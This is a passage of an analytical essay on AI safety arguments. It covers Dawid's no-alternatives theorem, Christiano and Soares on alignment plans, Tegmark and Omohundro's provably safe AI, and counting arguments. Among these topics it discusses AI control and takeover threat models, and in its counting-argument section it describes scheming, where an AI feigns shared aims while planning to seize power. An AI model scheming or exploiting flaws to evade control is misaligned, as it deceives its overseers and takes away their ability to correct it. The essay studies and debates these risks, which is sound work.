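- A5: For at least two possible values of Y, the smaller value makes T strictly more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes a failed search strictly more likely.

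From these, Dawid and colleagues prove that P(T | F) > P(T). In words, the failed search raises the probability that the favoured theory is right. The proof rewrites the difference P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) as half the sum, over all difficulties j and all pairs of values i and k of Y, of

dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ).

Here dⱼ is the probability of difficulty j, yᵢ is the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ is the probability that the theory is right given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ is the probability that a search fails given i alternatives and difficulty j. A3 and A4 ensure that the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. A5 makes at least one term positive. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

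This supports a little of what Yudkowsky said, since it is not a fallacy to count a failed search as evidence. But the theorem guarantees only that the theory's probability rises, and the rise can be tiny. Dawid and colleagues identify the main reason, which is that a failed search also makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and it may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

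### A worked example

Suppose someone favours one AI design and wants to know whether any others work. Before anyone searches, she thinks there is a 20% chance that no others work and an 80% chance that five do. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that such designs are hard to find. If no others work, a search is certain to fail. If five do, a search has a 90% chance of failing when they are hard to find and a 10% chance when they are easy to find. The table applies these numbers to 1,000 imaginary cases.

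| Situation | All cases | Cases where the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| No alternatives, hard problem | 140 | 140 |
| No alternatives, easy problem | 60 | 60 |
| Five alternatives, hard problem | 560 | 504 |
| Five alternatives, easy problem | 240 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 728 |

The search fails in 728 cases, and in 200 of them there are no alternatives. So the failure raises the probability of "no alternatives" only from 20% to 27%, and that of a hard problem from 70% to 88%. The most likely situation by far is that five other designs work and the searchers missed them.

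If she had known from the start that the problem was easy, only the two "easy" rows would matter. Of the 84 failures in those rows, 60 would be cases with no alternatives, so the probability that none exist would be 71%. If she had known that the problem was hard, the probability would be only 22%. A failed search is strong evidence only if the searchers would probably have found an alternative had there been one. To raise the probability from 20% to 95%, the search would have to be so good that, if five alternatives existed, it would miss all of them only about once in 76 attempts.

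This is awkward for anyone who argues both that AI safety is extremely hard and that only one approach can work. The stronger their case that safety is hard, the less they can conclude about the other approaches from a failure to find one that works.

So far the example has left out whether the favoured design itself works. Several designs can work at once, and if five others do, the problem may be fairly easy to solve, which could make the favoured design *more* likely to work. A4 assumes that extra rivals never help the favoured theory. That assumption is natural in physics, where theories that make different predictions can't all be right.

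Suppose that the favoured design has a 40% chance of working if five other designs work, but only a 10% chance if no others do. Suppose also that its overall chance is 34% before the search and 32% after the search fails. The failed search has slightly strengthened the claim that nothing else works, but it has also made the favoured design slightly less likely to work. The theorem does not cover this case, because the case violates A4.

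It is also possible that no design works. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss people who see half a dozen plans for surviving superintelligence and assume that at least one must have a chance (*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on their book's website). They reply that alchemists in the year 1100 could have proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, and none would have worked. The comparison counts equally against an argument by elimination, because refuting five of the alchemists' plans would not have shown that the sixth worked.

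### Objections to the theorem

A2 looks doubtful for AI, since a problem may be hard because it has few solutions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that does not need this assumption. A failed search therefore still raises the probability of "no alternatives", though not necessarily by much. In the example, suppose the problem is hard in 90% of the cases without alternatives and in 65% of the others, so that 70% of all cases are still hard. The failed search then raises the probability of "no alternatives" to 29% instead of 27%.

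A4 and A5 are more vulnerable. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, argues that they beg the question. Dawid and colleagues justify them by saying that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to select the true theory, so they are more likely to have the right one if there are fewer to choose from. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists develop a theory for reasons rather than picking one at random, and he sees no obvious reason why its probability should depend on how many unknown rivals exist. Anyone who doubts that a failed search can support a theory will also doubt A4, so the proof won't persuade them.

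He also offers a less convincing counterexample. Ten rival hypotheses each have a probability of 10%. Five imply a certain background assumption, and the other five contradict it. When scientists rule out one of the first five, the probability of the assumption drops from 50% to about 44%. Van Basshuysen thinks this drop should count against the four remaining hypotheses that imply the assumption, and he calculates that each falls slightly below 10% even though it now has fewer rivals. But the ordinary calculation already includes the drop, because it gives each of the nine surviving hypotheses about 11%, and those four add up to 44%. Lowering them again counts the same evidence twice. His general objection does not depend on this example, and it is especially relevant to AI, where designs need not compete.

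Another dispute is about the starting probabilities. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argued that a failed search for alternatives can be significant evidence only for someone whose starting probabilities are implausibly tuned. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. That condition matters when the argument is applied to AI safety. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), the no-alternatives argument cannot provide significant support by itself, because scientists may not have been "diligent or clever enough" to find an alternative. The argument becomes stronger when earlier theories with the same kind of support went on to predict experiments correctly.

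Unlike particle physics, research on controlling superhuman AI has no record of successful predictions, because nobody has yet had a superhuman AI on which to test them. Dawid and colleagues see a similar problem in philosophy, whose theories also have no record of empirical testing. So even a reader who accepts the theorem cannot use past successes to estimate how much evidence a failed search for safe designs provides.

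### Designs nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to distrust such searches, the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, even though their evidence supported theories nobody had yet conceived of just as well. Later scientists then adopted one of those theories. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives too.

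Philosophers dispute how far this inference goes. Moti Mizrahi argues in *An absurd consequence of Stanford's new induction over the history of science* that accepting it would lead to an absurd result. But that dispute is about whether to believe established scientific theories, many of which have passed demanding tests. The claim that only one AI design can work has passed no comparable tests, so we can doubt it for Stanford's reason without doubting well-tested theories in chemistry.

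*Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* applies a similar thought to AI. People are bad at noticing gaps in their own knowledge, so they can feel they have exhausted a subject when much of it is still unexplored. These gaps may include answers to questions nobody has asked, or facts whose relevance becomes clear only after somebody drops a hidden assumption.

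In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future containing ideas that nobody has had yet, so he does not treat the present list of designs as complete. Someone who believes in such a textbook can argue that we should not build powerful AI until we have it, but cannot easily argue that one design must be right because all the others on today's list fail.

A defender of uniqueness can respond to the problem by finding a general reason why every other kind of design must fail, including designs nobody has thought of. That would be an impossibility argument, which wouldn't rely on a search. Otherwise, people can look for more designs. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), a critique of Dawid's ideas from within physics, recommends this approach. It treats the no-alternatives argument as counterproductive and sees deliberately multiplying rival theories as the only useful part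 of the reasoning behind it.

### Did anyone examine the best rivals?

Even a complete list of designs doesn't help if the people who rejected them did not examine them properly. Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, made this complaint in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He still agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and that no current plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision.

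Christiano disputed how much Yudkowsky could infer from his own experience. *AGI Ruin* had called both CEV and corrigibility unworkable. Christiano replied that MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility was not much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. He said that society had put very little total effort into the problem, and he thought MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. In terms of the worked example, he was saying that MIRI's search would probably have failed whether or not a coherent formula existed.

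Christiano also argued that finding a fault in one version of a research proposal does not refute it, because the claim is usually that *some* way of carrying out the idea will work, and later researchers can choose another version. To reject the whole approach, a critic has to engage with its strongest existing form and explain why the fault would remain as people learned more. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky had not done this, and that *AGI Ruin* did not engage meaningfully with the most serious hopes for solving the problem.

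He may have overstated this. In 2018 MIRI had published *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's long critique of Christiano's plan, with Christiano's replies inserted. The plan was to combine many weak, aligned agents into a more capable system without introducing dangerous goals, and then repeat the process. Yudkowsky objected that combining aligned parts does not guarantee an aligned whole. Thousands of well-meaning people who each follow simple instructions may together run a program that none of them understands, and their good intentions will not influence what it does.

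As a concrete test, Yudkowsky imagined agents that each live for one day and can learn algebra in that time. He could not see how any number of them would invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running some other AI. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but disagreed about how far people can divide up intellectual work. He suggested finding simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiments.

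This was a serious examination of a serious rival, but it was inconclusive, and Yudkowsky acknowledged its limits. He said that he might be attacking a straw version of the plan, and that he could not describe Christiano's view in a way Christiano would accept. He complained that the plan left too many details open, and that he could not find a consistent way to fill them in that made it work. He and Soares later made a similar complaint about Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* calls one of LeCun's presentations "notably short on specifics", which made it hard to criticise in detail. Christiano can fairly ask critics to address the strongest version of a plan, but they can't do that until someone has written it down.

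The best answer to Christiano's complaint came from Soares the following month. Soares reviewed a series of current plans, many of them from named researchers, and argued that nearly all of them missed the same problem, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly start to work far outside the situations in which it was trained, while its alignment will not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who invented birth control.

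Soares then asked how each plan would cope. One was to train AI to be truthful. He replied that nobody knows how to keep such an AI aimed even at something as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to specify. Another was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He expected the second system to become unable to read the first one's concepts just when the reports mattered most. A third plan, from the researcher Eric Drexler, was to divide the work among narrow AI services. Soares thought these would either be too weak to matter or include an AI that posed the whole problem again.

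This is a better argument than a list of separate failures, because a single cause that defeats many plans may also defeat plans nobody has proposed yet. It therefore partly answers the problem of unconceived alternatives. But it depends on whether the sharp left turn will happen. Christiano thinks developers will train AI continuously as its intelligence gradually grows, so its alignment will never have to survive one drastic leap. If he is right, Soares's shared objection is much weaker against all the plans.

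Soares conceded that his imaginary dialogues with the researchers probably misrepresented their plans in important ways, and that he was summarising his views without arguing for them in full. He did think that John Wentworth's plan, which was to identify concepts that any intelligent system would share, addressed the right problem, although he doubted that it would succeed. He also called solving the sharp left turn necessary but not sufficient for safety. So even if his whole argument is correct, it supports one requirement for a safe design and leaves open which of the designs that meet it to choose.

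### How to judge a search

When someone argues that a design must be right because a search found nothing else, these questions help to show how much the search is worth:

- How long did it last, and how much work went into it? Fox and Sotala noted that the institute had very few researchers in 2013, and nine years later Christiano still considered society's total effort very small.
- How wide was it? Twenty versions of one idea are a narrower search than five different ideas. It also matters whether the searchers rejected the strongest version of each idea or only the first one they met.
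- Who searched? In the worked example, if ten teams search independently and all fail, the probability of "no alternatives" rises to 51%, compared with 27% for one team. If the ten teams share the same teachers and assumptions, they may count for little more than one.
- Would they have recognised a working design? It helps if the same people have found unexpected solutions before, or have correctly predicted which approaches would fail.
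- Did the favoured design face the same objections? Christiano thought that most of the core difficulties in his plan would also trouble the theoretical research that MIRI preferred. An objection that defeats every design, including the favoured one, gives no reason to choose it.

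## Testing the argument that only a proven design is safe

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that any design that isn't provably safe must fail. If they are right, there is no need to search for rival designs. They claim that if a powerful AI's safety has no mathematical proof, the system has a flaw that a clever enough adversary will probably find.

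### From a trained network to proved code

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned in billions of numbers that people cannot easily interpret. Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep using networks to learn things, but generally not to run them in powerful deployed systems. They propose three steps:

1. AI discovers the knowledge or algorithm that people want, such as a better way to translate text.
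2. AI rewrites it as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a written specification. Computer scientists call this *proof-carrying code*.
3. A global standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to refuse any code that lacks a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to turn what a network has learned into code. The model could write the code itself, much as a physicist who can predict how objects fall can also write down the equations. Or a second AI could examine the network's internal workings and translate them. They concede that the first way may require an AI that already matches human intelligence, and some researchers think it will be too late by then.

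People could trust a proof that an untrusted AI wrote because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. There are about a trillion strings of 40 binary symbols. If the AI can split the problem into two parts that need 20 symbols each, it has only about two million strings to search. But the time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length, and one checker is 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let the AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, draws the same conclusion about language models, even though they sometimes produce nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

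Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the plan with the example of terrorists who want to use AI to make a deadly virus. The design software would not produce the virus, the chips would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and then the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

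### Does a missing proof mean a flaw?

Their argument that nothing else will do has five premises and a conclusion:

- If a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. This is Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems.
- Even the largest computer has a finite number of possible states.
- So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
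- A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
- If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
- Therefore, people need technology for which a safety proof exists.

In logic, a model of some axioms is anything, real or imaginary, that satisfies them. The theorem therefore implies that if a statement can't be proved from the axioms, some model of them violates it, but that model need not be the actual machine. Suppose our axioms state that a laboratory door opens only for people who know the code, but not who knows it. We can't prove that no intruder will open the door, because an intruder who knows the code is consistent with the axioms. The real laboratory may have no such intruder, in which case the door is secure and we lack a proof only because our description is incomplete.

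Tegmark and Omohundro could answer that we should complete the description. If we know exactly how a finite, isolated machine works, we can in principle list every state it can reach and check each one, so every true safety property of this kind has a proof. Their third premise is correct for such a machine. But the list can be too long to check. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and no computer will ever go through them all.

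There is often a short proof. If a program starts at zero and repeatedly adds two, it takes only a couple of lines to prove that it never reaches an odd number, however much memory it has. For other programs, a true safety property may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. Even a superintelligent attacker would not find a flaw in such a system, because there is none. So the argument supports "if no proof exists, there is a flaw" but not "if nobody has a proof, there is a flaw". People who must decide whether to switch on an AI can only observe whether somebody has a proof.

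Omohundro later gave a more cautious version in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending a related approach. He wrote that a complex system with no formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This is a claim about how engineering usually turns out, and the history of software supports it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a security hole in the Unix program Bash that went unnoticed for 25 years. Such cases show that complex software usually contains flaws, but not that an AI will want to exploit them.

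The argument depends on a malicious AGI or user, because an AI with good goals might notice a flaw and report it. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that careful developers can't stop others from running dangerous AI. They point to a Meta language model that leaked within a week of its release to researchers, and to an anonymous hacker who altered another model and gave it the goal "Destroy Humanity". These are good reasons to strengthen the world's computers against attack. But they also make the plan much more demanding, because it now depends on every maker of powerful chips following the same standard, which no theorem can guarantee.

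### Programs built to be checked

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes nearly the opposite claim, that nobody could prove a powerful AI safe even if somebody managed to build a safe one. If that were right and only proven designs were safe, no design for a powerful AI would be safe.

The most mathematical version of this claim uses the halting problem. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q and, if Q finishes, does something unsafe. Assuming Q itself does nothing unsafe, the new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. Henry Gordon Rice proved a general result of this kind in 1953, and Alfonseca and colleagues later used it to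 argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained.

CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem is about *arbitrary* programs, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

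Proof-carrying code avoids the difficulty because the hardware doesn't have to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe. It only checks the proof that comes with the program, and refuses to run the program if the proof is missing or invalid. As a result, it also refuses many safe programs. Rice's theorem allows a check of this kind, but doesn't settle whether people can write a program that is both highly intelligent and simple enough to prove safe. CSER accepts that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice.

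### Proofs about a description of the world

Even a valid proof applies to a real machine only if the machine matches the description used in the proof, as the rowhammer attack on memory chips shows. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same general point by citing Einstein's 1921 remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality.

Tegmark and Omohundro know about such attacks and describe one in which a rare instruction gradually charges a capacitor hidden in a chip until it lets an attacker in. They also list limiting the errors in mathematical descriptions of hardware as a problem for other researchers to solve. So the plan's guarantee depends on a problem the paper leaves open.

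Andrew Dickson, whose critique the essay on guaranteed safe AI quotes and answers, argues that a proof about software doesn't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers proved that software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't make the program fail. Dickson therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, or strong guarantees that drones will never harm anyone. He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors.

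Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, raises further objections, although he likes formal verification and maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million developers. He argues that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He thinks proving things about a model of the world instead doesn't help much, because someone must then show that this model is accurate: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He also doubts that verified tools can replace generally capable AI. Ordinary code would do worse than machine learning at what machine learning does best, and a simple loop that gets the best action from a tool and carries it out turns the tool into an agent.

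Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs that responds to some of these points. Before a powerful AI's output takes effect, a verifier checks it against a safety specification, using a formal model of what the output would do in the world. The proofs are therefore about the output's effects rather than the network's billions of numbers. Its defenders say that the world model can be vague as long as it never underestimates the danger. For example, a model can support a guarantee by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. They suggest that we could similarly rule out a virus infecting people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole human body. Because this test errs on the side of caution, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

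The defenders add that a guarantee doesn't have to mean zero risk. It could be a proof that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. If something happens that the model did not predict, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system. Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor helps check that. But he is right that people would then be relying on more than the proof.

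His complaint about scope is stronger. He says advocates describe the approach as suitable for closed, well-understood settings when critics question its feasibility, but say that near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. The defenders consider the approach promising for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for an AI able to discover and exploit new physics. Those systems would need some other method, if one works. The defenders also recommend a portfolio of approaches, so they answer many of the objections by giving up the claim in Tegmark and Omohundro's subtitle.

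The dispute about DNA machines shows a similar retreat. The 2023 paper describes AI that would not synthesise biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds thought this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they had never meant a machine that works out which DNA is safe. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse all others. That is much more feasible, but the proof would cover only the machine's refusal of unlisted sequences, and people would have to rely on the board's judgement that the listed ones are safe.

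### "Only guaranteed" is weaker than "only safe"

Tegmark and Omohundro are also more cautious in the body of their paper than in its subtitle. The abstract calls their approach the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. They introduce the main argument by calling the approach "likely the only way to avoid existential risk". They conclude that it "may be the only guaranteed solution to the control problem", which is a claim only about guarantees.

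They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people are extremely confident that it is. They allow that an infrastructure could in theory be provably safe even if nobody had written down or checked the proof. They object that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it concerns what people can know about an AI's safety, not whether the AI is safe.

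Whether a design must be proven safe depends on how much risk people will accept. If they accept none, only a proof could be enough, and even a proof leaves the risk that the description it relies on is wrong. If they accept a small risk, other evidence might be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But drug companies win approval with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence and not mathematical proof, so the comparison supports a demand for strong evidence better than a demand for proof.

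Even if every safe AI needed a proof, many different designs could meet that requirement. The 2023 paper describes two architectures. In one, proved code replaces the neural network. In the other, which Omohundro has since emphasised, the network keeps running but must supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Developers could also prove that systems meet very different specifications, such as stopping when their operators tell them to or never connecting to the internet. Requiring a proof determines how people check a system and rules out systems that nobody can check this way, but it leaves open the goals, the training method and much of the architecture.

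Tegmark and Omohundro end by arguing that losing control of a superintelligence might be humanity's worst mistake ever, so supporters of other approaches "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". They add that passing tests for known risks is necessary but not sufficient. Whether this demand is fair depends on who should carry the burden of proof. A rival who promises a low risk instead of a guarantee can't meet it. Tegmark and Omohundro can't yet fully meet it either because, as they acknowledge, some components of their own plan don't exist.

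### What AI-written proofs have changed

When the paper appeared in 2023, writing the proofs was one of the plan's biggest obstacles. Verifying even a small operating-system kernel took experts a huge effort. AI has since made such proofs far easier to write.

In November 2025, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that when people supplied the specification, AI could write both the code and the proof for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The figures come from a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. Most tasks required only one function. Dafny and the tool used for Rust search for much of the proof automatically, but in Lean the model has to write out more of the steps.

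Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of verifying existing code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one tested model solved. The best single model reached about 89%, which is still a large improvement.

By late 2026, AI was verifying much larger programs. On *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that asks for whole software projects in Lean, the best system completed 27 of 43 projects, and 10 were too hard for every system tested. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million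 Lines of Proofs*). In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions, in more than three million lines of Lean.

These results are strong evidence against the view that complex software cannot be proven correct. They also reduce what people have to trust. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that proofs about the finished machine code no longer depend on the compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip. People still have to trust the description of the machine, the checker and the definitions. Keles therefore wants engineers to state which properties of their software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified".

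Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to say what a system should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, think the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and models (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). Even experts can get a short specification wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because they couldn't prove the false statement. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

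Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a checker's approval can leave unproven. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises using an earlier team's method for producing verified code. On one set of exercises, the checker accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no general statement of what the result should be. The checker had confirmed things like the program finishing, but had assumed that the example answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, not the earlier method. They then tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of exercises, 11% and 15% of its verified solutions still failed hidden tests. Their example of how this can happen is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the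 specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

Anyone can see that the answer should be 7, and a simple test exposes the mistake. It would be much harder to notice a gap in a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", which Tegmark and Omohundro give as an example of a complex requirement. They want people to write the specifications with help from AI. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, a presentation on verifying Signal and other software, Tegmark (2026) still has humans write the specifications, while AI agents can write the proofs.

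The successes of 2026 also involved conventional software, so they don't show that anyone can turn what a powerful neural network knows into code. Tegmark conjectures that this will become easier as networks become more intelligent. He says that cats can't write code at all, while people can express a modest fraction of what they know in it. If much of a network's ability can't be translated into code, the proved version will be weaker than the original, and competitors will have a reason to run the original.

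The British funding agency ARIA (2025) said in November that it had cancelled the machine-learning part of its programme on mathematically assured AI and widened the rest to include verifying software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will now demonstrate its tools in cybersecurity. Secure software would be valuable whichever approach to AI safety is right, because even a developer who relies on monitoring an AI, or on being able to switch it off, needs computers that neither the AI nor a thief can break into.

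## Testing the argument that safe designs are rare

Another argument for uniqueness starts from an AI's goals rather than from how people check it. The small-target claim is that human values are so complicated, and so easy to ruin by leaving something out, that almost any goals an AI could end up with would lead to disaster. People often treat this as if it meant that only one design can be safe.

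### Complex and fragile values

The best-known version of this argument is *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), which claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals. Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and lead lives he couldn't understand, but he thinks only minds with something like our values would create it. He expects other minds to fill the universe with something pointless, such as paperclips.

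Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not the real thing, might spend eternity enjoying discoveries it never made. Or a mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to experience them, though he isn't sure this is possible.

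The argument combines two claims. Complexity means that human values have many parts, so an AI is unlikely to acquire them all by luck. Fragility means that some parts are indispensable, so an AI with 90% of them may not produce 90% of the good. Yudkowsky later compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to him. He claims only that more than one part is indispensable, not that all of them are. His examples also assume a mind powerful enough to arrange the whole future as it likes. An AI that only plans train timetables can lack a human value such as boredom without doing any harm.

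Giving an AI an extra value may be less dangerous than leaving one out. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises W + U, where U measures everything people value and W measures something else on a scale from zero to one. W can add at most one unit to the total, so the AI will never give up more than one unit of U to raise it. If losing one unit of U hardly matters, the world this AI makes will still be good. On this view, the fragile part is defining values, which are fairly robust once fully spelled out.

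Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's preferences would combine so neatly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect preferences to distort one another. An AI that wanted to preserve people might also want to edit them, as kind people might edit painful parasites out of nature. An AI that cared slightly about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions.

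Yudkowsky and Soares also soften the 2009 argument. They don't expect anyone to build an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, because engineers skilled enough to do that could almost surely keep the AI from acting before they had finished. They also don't think engineers would have to list human values one by one, since an AI could in principle have a goal that points at people and what they are trying to do. They consider this very hard and out of reach for today's training methods, but they call the right kind of caring a narrow target that people could hit. The number of human values is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think the task is impossible.

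### Counting goals

The small-target claim becomes a prediction about real AI through a *counting argument*:

- An AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals.
- Only a tiny share of those goals would let people flourish.
- So unless we have a strong reason to expect training to favour that share, the AI will probably end up with a dangerous goal.

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to like red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements, approving looks, or some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted during training, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter AI. Their evidence is human evolution, which Soares also used in arguing for the sharp left turn. Sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but few rushed to donate.

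Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticized the researcher Joe Carlsmith's argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to take power. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest AI would need fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest AIs, so training will probably produce a schemer.

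Belrose and Pope answer this argument with a parody. Suppose we train a neural network to add numbers below 10,000, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 different functions get all 992 examples right. Practically all of them give wrong sums for almost every other pair. By the same reasoning, we should expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on the other pairs. In a real experiment of this kind, the network learned to add pairs it had never seen.

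Networks can represent the bad functions, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that do by rewarding them for failing on new data. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good one, yet ordinary training still avoided them. We can therefore infer very little about how often training finds a bad network from how many exist.

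The result of a counting argument also depends on what we count, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a triangle with equal sides and its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to draw the line, and we likewise have to specify how to pick a "random" AI. The post still allows that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the way of counting is from how developers actually train AI.

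*Counting Arguments and AI*, by the writer SE Gyges, makes a similar objection. It compares the book's argument to the creationist claim that proteins can't have evolved because so few possible proteins work. Evolution makes new proteins by changing existing ones. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so one could easily arise from the other. Developers likewise start from human writing and earlier AI systems. The comparison is weakened by the fact that natural selection directly tests whether a protein works, while training tests how an AI behaves when people are still in charge. If those tests can't distinguish a safe AI from a dangerous one, starting from human writing may not be enough.

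### The defenders' better version

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, used this point to repair the argument. He proposed giving simpler minds more weight, rather than counting all possible minds equally, because training seems to favour simpler ones. The rule for addition is much simpler than a list of 992 sums followed by nonsense, so this version correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

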